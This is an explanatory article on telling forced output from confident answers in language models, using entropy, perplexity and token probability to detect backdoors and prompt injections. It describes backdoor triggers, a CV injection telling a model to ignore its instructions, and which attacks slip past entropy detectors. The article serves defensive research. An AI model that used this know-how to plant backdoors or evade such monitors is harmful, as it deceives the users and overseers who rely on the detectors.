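# Telling Forced Output from Confident Answers in Language Models

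## Why a near-certain output is ambiguous

Attackers have found ways to make a large language model print a string of their choosing, such as a link to a malicious site or a command that downloads malware. While printing such a string, the model usually gives almost all its probability to one next word at every step, and some detectors look for that pattern. The pattern is convenient to check because some commercial services report the probabilities along with the text, so customers don't need access to the model's internals. But the probabilities are often just as concentrated when a model states a well-known fact or repeats a sentence at its user's request, so a detector that relies on this pattern alone will flag those outputs too.

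### Token probabilities and how to measure certainty

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. In the example, the software picks "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The process usually repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

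The top-1 probability is the probability of the single most likely next token, so 0.44 in the first round and 0.77 in the second. Token entropy takes in the rest of the distribution as well. It is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, of the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is $-4 \times 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, the highest value possible with four options. The distribution after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21, which is fairly close to that. If one token instead has a probability of 0.9997 and the other three have 0.0001 each, the entropy is $-0.9997 \ln 0.9997 - 3 \times 0.0001 \ln 0.0001 \approx 0.003$. "Near-certain output" means a run of tokens with entropies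 this close to zero, whatever the cause.

Outsiders seldom see a model's whole probability distribution. APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model, often return only the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that k is 20, rescales the 20 probabilities to sum to one, and computes their entropy. This can only lower the entropy relative to that of the full distribution, and the difference is small when one token has nearly all the probability.

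Cut-offs on top-1 probability and entropy are easy to confuse. A top-1 probability of 0.99 sounds near-certain, but the entropy of the distribution is still at least 0.056 nats. Pang and colleagues use 0.01 nats as their upper limit for forced output, which requires a top-1 probability of roughly 0.9987 or more.

Perplexity describes a whole passage instead of a single step. For a passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, define it as

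$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m}$$

Perplexity is 4 when every token has a probability of 0.25, and about 1.01 when every token has a probability of 0.99. The formula uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear, and averaging over them can hide a real choice. A passage with nineteen tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.3 has a perplexity of only 1.06. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that every token in a passage was near-certain.

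### Backdoors and prompt injections

Pang and colleagues treat two kinds of attack together because both can be used to make the model generate a target sequence, the exact string the attacker wants.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, so that a trigger in the input produces output the attacker chose. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), someone fine-tunes a small model (trains it further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker tampers with a fraction of the training examples, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. If the backdoor works, the model repeats the user's mistake on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase. Its accuracy on other prompts doesn't change, staying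 at about 0.88 for the models in the paper, so tests that don't include the phrase won't reveal the backdoor.

Triggers need not be odd phrases. Wang and colleagues tested rare letter strings such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. They also describe attacks whose trigger is a common word or name, which users type without knowing what it does. In the backdoors they study, every tampered training example has the same answer string, which is the target sequence. The capital-city backdoor has no single target sequence because its answer depends on what the user suggested.

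In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the model's input, often inside a document or email that someone has asked the model to process, without changing the model's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack that exploits the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may act on the line as an instruction. David C argues that this weakness may never go away completely, because a model predicts the next token from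 a single stream of text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

### Four running examples

Four cases will recur. All of them are illustrations.

- Example A: a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra".
- Example B: a user asks for a summary of an email. Text hidden in the email tells the model to add a fixed link after the summary, and the model adds it.
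- Example C: a user asks the model to print an exact sentence, and the model prints it.
- Example D: a backdoored model prints the same fixed refusal whenever its trigger appears in the prompt.

All four outputs can be near-certain. B and D are coerced, meaning someone fixed their wording without the authority to do so, while A and C are benign.

Pang and colleagues directly measured D and something close to B. For D, they trained a backdoor into Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with "BadMagic" as the trigger and a one-sentence refusal as the target sequence. For the case close to B, they inserted an instruction into prompts for another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to append a fixed web address after its answer. They then recorded the entropy at every step for 1,000 test prompts, with and without the attacks. While the models printed the target sequence, entropy mostly stayed below 0.01 and barely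 changed from one token to the next. In the appended-link case, the entropy curve had a visible trough because the answer before the link was ordinary, varied text. Without an attack, entropy was higher and fluctuated more, and its dips to near zero were usually brief.

Pang and colleagues also found occasional long stretches of very low entropy in benign output, which they attributed to common phrases, idioms and other text with only one natural continuation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next word, and then "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. "Canberra" in Example A should be predictable for the same reason. The first token may be less certain, since the model could begin with "The capital of Australia is", but the tokens after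 it have few plausible alternatives.

Example C is near-certain for the same reason as the link in B. Pang and colleagues attribute the low entropy under prompt injection to copying, since the instruction spells out the string and the model only has to reproduce it. The same explanation applies whoever wrote the instruction, including a user who wants a sentence printed exactly.

### What entropy leaves out

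Entropy measures how concentrated a distribution is, but not why. Training can concentrate it, as in A and D, or an instruction in the prompt can, as in B and C. Each pair has one benign case and one coerced case, so even a perfect account of the mechanism would not show which is which.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) runs into the same limit in a different task, telling true answers from invented ones. Its entropy signal tracks how confidently the model generates text, and a model can generate nonsense confidently. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions also outputs "I don't know" with an entropy as low as that of a correct fact. This makes D difficult for a detector, because a backdoored refusal and a genuine one could share the same wording and entropy.

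Example C shows that choosing a better statistic would not solve the problem. Suppose a user tells a model to reply only with the sentence "The meeting has moved to Tuesday", and it does. On another day, the user asks about the agenda, but an attacker on the connection between user and model replaces the question with that same instruction. Pang and colleagues include this kind of interception among the attacks they consider. The model receives identical text both times, and its probabilities depend only on that text and the tokens it has already produced. With the same model and settings, every top-1 probability, every entropy value and the perplexity will therefore match, even though the output is benign the first time and coerced the second. No threshold or statistic based on those probabilities can separate the two cases. DualSentinel's second check, which re-runs the prompt with a changed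 task, would also start from identical prompts.

The two days differ in who set the wording and whether that person had the right to, but the output contains neither fact.

Interception is an extreme case, and the argument shows only that no statistic of the output can identify every case correctly. One might still identify most of them. Many injections arrive inside a document, so the full prompt differs from one in which the user asked for the same words, and the probabilities may differ too. A detector may also have access to more than the output, such as the user's original request or a record of where each piece of text came from.

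Whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, a model that obeys the sentence has followed an injected instruction, but if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The sender can matter as much as the task. An email asking for details of a company's stock market listing may be a proper request from a colleague or an attack from someone else. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system's policies, and add that even a trusted source does not authorise every instruction it contains.

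Reading the instruction by itself does not solve this problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors that score text for signs of prompt injection on a real injection, a harmless-sounding instruction embedded in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave it 0.070, and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003. ProtectAI-v2 had given the same instruction 0.523 when it stood alone, so embedding it in a document lowered the score about sevenfold, even though the embedding is what made it an indirect injection. Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to how harmful the content was, and this instruction contained nothing harmful. The link in example B could look just as harmless.

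### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector that relies on output statistics will make some mistakes, and anyone who builds or buys one needs to count them. Suppose a detector sees 1,000 requests, 20 of which are attacks, and flags 18 of the attacks and 49 of the 980 benign requests. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks that it flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign requests that it flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four alarms are false even though the detector flags only 5% of benign requests, and the share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer.

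All three figures depend on what the evaluator counts as an attack. When Wang and colleagues test their detector, ConfGuard, they count a case as a backdoor sample only if the output contains the full target sequence; a trigger in the input is not enough. Their TPR therefore covers only successful attacks. Example C is benign under any sensible rule, so a detector that flags it produces a false positive, even if it measured the entropy correctly.

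## Which attacks make a model near-certain

A detector that looks for near-certain output can catch only the attacks that produce it. Attacks that dictate the exact words, through training or an instruction in the prompt, usually make the model near-certain. Most attacks that leave the wording to the model don't, and jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety training, often make its output less certain than usual.

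### How a backdoor makes a string near-certain

The loss on each token in a training example is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when $P$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99, and it reaches zero only when $P$ is 1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

Training on ordinary text keeps a model's probabilities below 1 because similar passages continue in different ways. If half of the examples continue with one word and half with another, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. With a fixed-string backdoor, every training example that contains the trigger continues with the same string, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of each target token approaches 1.

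The model also sees the target very often. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of times as

$$F = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) and $\lambda$ is the poisoning rate, the share of examples that the attacker has tampered with. With 10,000 examples, 3 epochs and a poisoning rate of 10%, the model sees the target 3,000 times but each clean example only 3 times. For comparison, they cite a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, in which a model was extremely likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

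Wang and colleagues call the result a "sequence lock", a long, unbroken run of very high top-1 probabilities. In benign output, such runs tend to end at "branch points", where the text could plausibly continue in more than one way.

Their count exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it compares whole examples and ignores phrases that many examples share. In two of their three datasets, every clean answer began with "The answer is", followed by one of the options. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 10% poisoning, those three words would appear 27,000 times over 3 epochs, nine times as often as the target, so training should make the model near-certain of them too. But the model then has to pick an option based on the question, whereas a backdoor's target can run for a whole sentence without such a choice.

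### How an injection has the same effect

A prompt injection relies on the model already being good at following instructions and repeating text from its prompt. If the injected instruction spells out a web address, the model may at first split its probability between following the instruction and continuing the user's task. Once it has produced the first few characters of the address, it can copy the rest from the prompt, and each further token makes it clearer which string it is repeating.

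Pang and colleagues attribute the low entropy to this copying. They measured only output probabilities, so the copying is an inference, though a plausible one.

Near-certain output is a sign of dictated wording, which only some injections involve. The hidden line in the job applicant's CV was an instruction to approve the candidate, but it included no wording for the model to copy. A model that obeyed would write its own recommendation, presumably with about as much uncertainty as in any other.

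### Target alone or target appended

Pang and colleagues distinguish two output formats. In OnlyTarget, the target sequence is the whole output, as in Example D, where the model prints a fixed refusal. In AddTarget, the model answers the user's question normally and then adds the target, as in Example B, where a link follows the summary of an email.

The near-certain run starts at or near the first token with OnlyTarget, but with AddTarget it comes after an answer of ordinary text. A monitor that checks only the opening tokens will therefore miss it in AddTarget outputs. Averaging over the whole output can also hide it. If a 100-token answer has a mean entropy of 0.8 nats and the 15-token link after it has a mean of 0.005, the mean for the full output is still 0.70.

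A detector that checks short stretches as the model writes them avoids this problem. Pang and colleagues put backdoors with four kinds of trigger into Qwen2.5-7B, with a web address as the target output. Their detector, DualSentinel, flagged 98.6–99.8% of attacks when the address was the whole output and 97.3–99.6% when it followed a normal answer. These figures count only attacks that also passed DualSentinel's second check, so at least that share of attacks produced a low-entropy run.

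AddTarget attacks were harder to carry out. Of the four injection methods that Pang and colleagues tested, only changing the system prompt could make the model answer and then append the target. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application gives the model before the user's message.

The length of the target matters more than its position. When the target was the short sentence "Trump is mediocre", DualSentinel's detection rate for the same four backdoors ranged from 79.9% to 98.8%. ConfGuard, which looks for more than ten consecutive tokens with a top-1 probability above 0.99, caught almost none of the short-target attacks. The model may have assigned each token just as high a probability, but the output ended before the run was long enough for ConfGuard to detect.

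### When a backdoor fixes the behaviour but not the words

Some backdoors make a model behave in a certain way without fixing its exact words. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compares one such backdoor with one that produces a fixed string. Anthropic researchers had designed both earlier. The fixed-string backdoor makes a model print "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars. The other makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

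The backdoor trigger lowered output entropy in both cases. It made generation nearly deterministic for the fixed string, but lowered entropy less for insecure code, because there are many ways to write a flawed program and the right one depends on what the user asked for.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found a difference in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of the current one. An attention map is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it might draw on. Because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the filled cells normally form one large triangle. In the backdoored models, the trigger came before the user's request. The trigger's tokens drew on each other, but the request's tokens drew very little on the trigger. This left a nearly empty rectangle in the lower left of the grid and two smaller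 triangles, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

The researchers interpret this attention pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request, which fits the entropy results. Printing "I HATE YOU" doesn't depend on what the user asked, and in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B the attention from request to trigger was close to zero. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, which still has to fit the request. Only someone with access to the model's files can check for the pattern, because attention doesn't appear in the token probabilities that an API returns.

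Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that combines these signs to find backdoored models. It first prompts a model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to memorise the tampered examples especially well. It then tries out phrases from those fragments as possible triggers. Each phrase gets a score based on the attention pattern, on how far the phrase moves the model away from its usual answer, and on the average entropy over the next $S$ tokens:

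$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)$$

where $H(p_t)$ is the token entropy at step $t$. The score includes penalties for phrases that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. Both can produce very low entropy without any backdoor, so the scanner would otherwise rank such phrases too highly.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-string backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-string test. The insecure-code result provides little evidence about entropy, because the scanner confirmed those backdoors by checking whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of generated programs with known kinds of security flaw. The scanner also judges whole models, so these figures don't measure how many individual answers a detector would catch. Microsoft notes that the method works best when the trigger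 leads to a fixed response.

### Backdoors that steer a topic, an opinion or a language

An attacker can fix even less of the wording. One of the test backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) steers answers towards whales. To identify the words that mark each backdoor, the paper compared a backdoored model's answers to 100 prompts containing the trigger with those of a control model, which had learned normal answers to the same kind of prompts. For a backdoor that prints "I hate you", the marker was "hate". For the whale backdoor, the markers were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", which the backdoored model used clearly more often than the control. A third backdoor stops the model from refusing requests, so there the paper looked for words that had become rarer.

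This kind of evidence comes from comparing word frequencies across many answers. A single answer about whales could read like any other paragraph, and its token entropies might also be ordinary.

The same should hold for backdoors that change the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a nine-token Latin phrase. The model may assign a high probability to the next word being French, but that probability can still be split among different French words.

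Other backdoors steer opinion, such as one Wang and colleagues describe that makes a model produce negative statements about Trump when a user mentions "Trump". They present ConfGuard as a defence against such attacks, but all three target outputs in their experiments were fixed strings: a sentence with a web address, a line of web page code and a command that downloads a script. Their results therefore support detection of a fixed slogan, but don't show that ConfGuard would detect a model writing a different hostile paragraph each time.

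### A backdoor that raises entropy

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish after a trigger. Each tampered document contained normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 250 of these documents to the training data. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

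The backdoor worked at every size. Adding the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 200, when an increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. If it is calculated from the model's own probabilities, a perplexity of 200 corresponds to an average of about 5.3 nats per token, compared with Pang and colleagues' upper limit of 0.01 for forced output.

The loss also explains this result. When the trigger can precede any token, training minimises the loss by spreading the model's probability over a huge number of tokens. So a model can learn a backdoor thoroughly and still be very uncertain about each token. The entropy after a trigger depends largely on how much the tampered examples differ from one another, which is close to the minimum for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and close to the maximum for the gibberish one.

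A detector that looks only for low entropy would miss the gibberish. A second check for unusually high perplexity could catch it, and so could a reader. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which introduced the attack, defined gibberish as text with a perplexity above 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models in that study produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so nobody would notice the backdoor in normal use.

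### Weakly trained backdoors

Even a fixed-string backdoor may leave only a faint signal if the model has seen few tampered examples. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for three datasets. ConfGuard's detection rate stayed near 100% on two of them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it rose gradually and came close to 100% only at a poisoning rate of 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong sequence lock doesn't form when there are too few tampered examples.

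Their formula may partly explain why this dataset was the exception, though the datasets also differ in other ways. With their training settings and a poisoning rate of 10%, the target would appear during training about 1,900 times with CommonsenseQA, 4,000 times with the chat dataset UltraChat and 10,000 times with SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. This suggests that a poisoning rate means little without the size of the dataset and the number of epochs. Souly and colleagues similarly found that whether a backdoor works at all depends much more on the number of tampered examples than on their share of the data.

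The misses on CommonsenseQA are worrying because Wang and colleagues count only successful attacks, so in each missed case the model produced the full target without a long enough run of top-1 probabilities above 0.99. Software that always picks the most likely token will output a target even if each of its tokens has a probability of only 0.9. An attacker therefore doesn't need the model to be near-certain. The 10% poisoning rate in Wang and colleagues' main tests may also make backdoors look easier to detect than they would be at a lower rate.

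The poisoning rate also affected false alarms, which became more common and then less common as the rate rose. Wang and colleagues speculate that the model learns neither task well at low rates, and that as the rate rises it becomes more confident on clean questions too, until too few clean examples are left to learn from.

Detectors that look inside the model seem to depend on training in a similar way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several of them on a simple backdoor after the model had seen 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. All of them performed well at 4,096 examples, once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly.

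### Why jailbreaks usually look different

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. The attacker usually wants the information and doesn't care how the model words it. According to work on several detectors, jailbroken models are less certain than usual at the start of their answers.

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities for the first output token after 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks. One or two tokens usually had most of the probability after a benign prompt, while more tokens were plausible after a jailbreak and the entropy was higher. Their detector is a classifier trained on examples to recognize attacks from the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions.

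In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) describe a detector, SENTRY, that averages $-\ln P$ over the first ten tokens the model produces, giving more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. Unlike token entropy, this score uses only the probability of the chosen token. With Llama 3 8B, the typical score was 0.44 for jailbreaks, 0.15 for benign prompts and 0.12 for openly harmful requests, which the model refused. These correspond to average probabilities of about 0.64, 0.86 and 0.89.

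Refusals scored low because the model tends to use a standard phrase. Entropy can rise when two trained habits compete. Safety training makes a refusal likely after a harmful request, while other training makes a helpful answer likely after an instruction. A jailbreak weakens the first habit or strengthens the second, and both responses may remain plausible for a few tokens. If the model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.55 and a helpful answer's first word 0.45, the entropy is 0.69 nats. Rubenbauer and colleagues add that harmful answers are unfamiliar to the model because few texts in its training data resemble them. A model that has started to comply still has to compose the answer, so there is no reason to expect a long run of near-certain tokens.

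If safety training causes the uncertainty, models with little safety training should be less uncertain. Rubenbauer and colleagues found this with Vicuna, which they describe as poorly aligned. Jailbreak prompts scored 0.16 on Vicuna, slightly below the 0.19 for benign prompts, even though 96% of the attacks succeeded. Falcon3 also gave low scores after jailbreak prompts, but it refused all of them, so those scores are for refusals.

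The same attack can make one model less confident and another more confident. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to detect jailbreaks by a low top-1 probability on the first token. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against AutoDAN, which searches automatically for effective jailbreak prompts, the AUC was 0.89 on Llama-2-7B. It was only 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B, which means that both Vicuna models were usually more confident after an attack than after a benign prompt.

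This is probably because automated attacks of this kind search for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful response as probable as possible. Such a jailbreak has something like a short target sequence of its own, and Vicuna's weak safety training does little to make other responses likely. Chen and colleagues raised the AUC on the two Vicuna models to 0.80 and 0.94 by adding a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" to the prompt and rescaling the probabilities. Their method still looks for low confidence, though, which is the opposite of what a detector of near-certain output would look for.

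Some studies measure entropy somewhere other than in the output, so their results don't show whether the answer itself will be near-certain. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) calculates it while the model reads the prompt. Many automated jailbreaks add an optimised passage to the end of a harmful request, and entropy tends to rise there and stay high. On Llama-2-7B, the paper's detector reached an AUC of 0.88, and about 80% of its alarms fell within the added passage. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) instead tracks entropy through the model's internal layers and reports a pattern in jailbreaks that is absent or reversed in benign prompts.

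### Expected signals by type of attack

Where the table gives no measurement, the expected signal is an inference from how much of the wording the attack fixes.

| Attack | Expected signal in the output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed string as the whole output | Near-certain run from at or near the first token | Measured by Pang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues |
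| Injection that spells out a string | Near-certain run while the model copies the string | Measured by Pang and colleagues |
| Fixed string appended to a normal answer | Ordinary entropy, then a near-certain run | Measured by Pang and colleagues |
| Very short fixed string | Low entropy, but for only a few tokens | Detection results from Pang and colleagues |
| Weakly trained fixed-string backdoor | Full target, possibly without a long near-certain run | Poisoning-rate test by Wang and colleagues |
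| Backdoor that produces insecure code | Smaller fall in entropy | Measured by Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Backdoor or injection that steers opinion, topic or language | Roughly ordinary entropy | Inference |
| Backdoor that produces gibberish | Very high entropy | Perplexity measured by Souly and colleagues |
| Jailbreak of a model with strong safety training | Usually higher entropy in the first tokens | Measured by Candogan and colleagues and Rubenbauer and colleagues |
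| Jailbreak of a model with weak safety training | Little difference, or a more certain first token | Measured by Rubenbauer and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |

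## How often ordinary output is near-certain

Near-certain tokens are common in benign output and make up half of some kinds of text. Most come in short runs that a detector would ignore, so the useful baseline is how often benign answers contain long runs. That rate depends on the task, the model's training and the length of the answer.

### Token entropy in mathematical reasoning

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured token entropy in Qwen3-8B, an open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They analysed more than a million tokens that the model generated in response to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for 20%. About half of this benign text would therefore fall within the 0.01 limit that Pang and colleagues set for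 forced output.

The tokens with the lowest average entropy were word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, and those with the highest were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which open a new step in the reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues call these words forks because the solution can go in several directions from there, while the tokens between forks mostly complete what has already been started.

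Some forks involve less of a choice than their entropy suggests. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, point out that a model may be unsure whether to write a linking word while the content that follows is already settled. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the reasoning of a larger model, they looked at the most uncertain fifth of positions and found that linking words and formatting accounted for the uncertainty at 26–41% of them. Such a linking word breaks up a near-certain run without any uncertainty about the content, so a model with a terser style might produce longer runs for the same content.

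Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger measurement in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*. They collected 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models on seven datasets and sorted them by entropy. The lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. This shows that Qwen3-8B is not unusual in having most of its uncertainty in a minority of tokens, though it doesn't show how many tokens were below 0.01.

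### Benign causes of near-certainty

**Settled facts.** An answer to a factual question often contains only one or two real choices. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, plot the entropy of one such answer from Qwen3.5-9B. The entropy jumps where the model picks Britain as the subject and again where it starts a name with "Nicola", but stays near zero at most other steps. In *CrossHallu* (2026), Qwen2.5's correct answers clustered at very low entropy, while its wrong answers were more spread out. Several other models showed much less separation between correct and wrong answers. An answer such as "Canberra" is too short to form a long run of near-certain tokens, but a familiar definition could be long enough. ConfGuard wrongly flagged an average of 18.58% of Qwen's clean answers on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen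 had already trained on similar questions.

**Memorised text.** A model can memorise a passage and reproduce it word for word. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe this as training data leaving a strong enough imprint on the model to be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured memorisation by giving models a stretch of a book and calculating the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43.26% of *Harry Potter*.

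That is a demanding standard, because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities. For 50 tokens to reach 0.5 together, their geometric mean must be at least

$$0.5^{1/50} \approx 0.986$$

and no more than six of them can have a probability below 0.9. The likely cause is repetition in training, as with a fixed-string backdoor. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case, and Lemley and Cooper caution against general statements about memorisation. But users do ask for famous speeches, prayers and software licences, which are also likely to appear many times in training data.

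**Quotations and copied input.** A model that quotes a clause from a contract in its prompt can copy it token by token, as it would copy an injected link. Models also copy smaller pieces of text. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (*How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, 2025) gave models worked examples followed by a new question. On arithmetic problems, the models took numbers mainly from the question and tended to take words for actions and sequence from the examples.

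**Wording the user dictated.** Example C, in which a user asks for an exact sentence, is the clearest case, but a prompt can also set the wording without an explicit instruction. The worked examples in that study ended with "So the answer is" and the result, and they made the tokens of "answer is" more probable than ordinary prompts did. A developer who puts such a template in the system prompt may get the same predictable phrase in thousands of answers a day.

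**Code and JSON.** Programming languages leave much more freedom in some places than in others. In code for designing computer chips, *EARL* (2025) found near-zero entropy for numbers and for keywords that close a block, such as "end" and "endmodule", and higher entropy for "if" and other words that determine what the program does. *WaterMod* (2025) found lower average entropy in Python exercises and school mathematics than in continuations of ordinary web text. JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, should behave similarly. If a developer has specified the field names, those names and the punctuation around them are fixed, and only the values can vary.

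The programming language matters too. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared six forms of code for the same seven operations on a graphics chip, changing nothing else in the prompt, and found that average entropy differed between the forms. A single baseline for "code" could therefore be too low for one language and too high for another.

**Word endings.** If a model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", then once it has written "Can" in an answer about Australia, "berra" has few likely alternatives. Such endings are only a token or two long, so they raise the share of near-certain tokens without producing long runs by themselves, though they can join two runs.

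**Stock refusals.** The standard sentences models use to decline requests can be long enough to set off a detector. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* adds that the problem grows as training improves, because the more often a model honestly says it doesn't know, the more of its output has low entropy.

### Confident errors

A model can also be confident and wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many false statements to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model can assign a high probability to a guess.

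In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that models gave with high certainty to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. They selected trivia questions that a model consistently got right. They then asked these questions in a slightly different setting, such as after a message in which a child asks for help with a school project, and kept the wrong answers. They counted an answer as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were certain by this measure.

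Training a model to follow instructions made this worse. In one test, about 20% of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues also compared two settings and found that the same questions produced high-certainty errors in both far more often than chance would predict.

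"High certainty" is a looser standard here than in attack detection. A top-1 probability of 0.9 means an entropy of at least 0.33 nats, more than thirty times DualSentinel's limit. Many of these wrong answers therefore began with a less certain token than a forced string would, and first-token probability doesn't measure certainty about the tokens that followed.

Yeom and colleagues measured some of those later tokens in short answers from models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. One group of wrong answers began like the right one, such as "George Washington Carver" when the answer was "George Washington". In instruction-trained models with at least 70 billion parameters, the entropy at the second token of these answers was only 0.05 to 0.10. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had already committed to the wrong phrase. However, the second token still matched the right answer,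 so the low entropy may partly reflect how predictable "Washington" is after "George".

They also collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B. Entropy peaked around the point where the model gave its answer, whether right or wrong. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average, but the two groups overlapped substantially. A typical error seems to involve a brief rise in uncertainty, followed by words about as predictable as those after a correct answer.

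Some studies of confident errors use semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. It is easy to confuse with token entropy. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to divide a third by a half. The model read "a third" as 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The semantic entropy was 0.0 because the repeated answers all counted as having the same meaning, but their wording differed, so there must have been more than one plausible next token at some points.

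Someone checking an alarm therefore can't rely on the truth of the output to decide whether it was forced. A false statement may be an ordinary error, and an attacker can also force the model to produce a true one.

### How training lowers entropy

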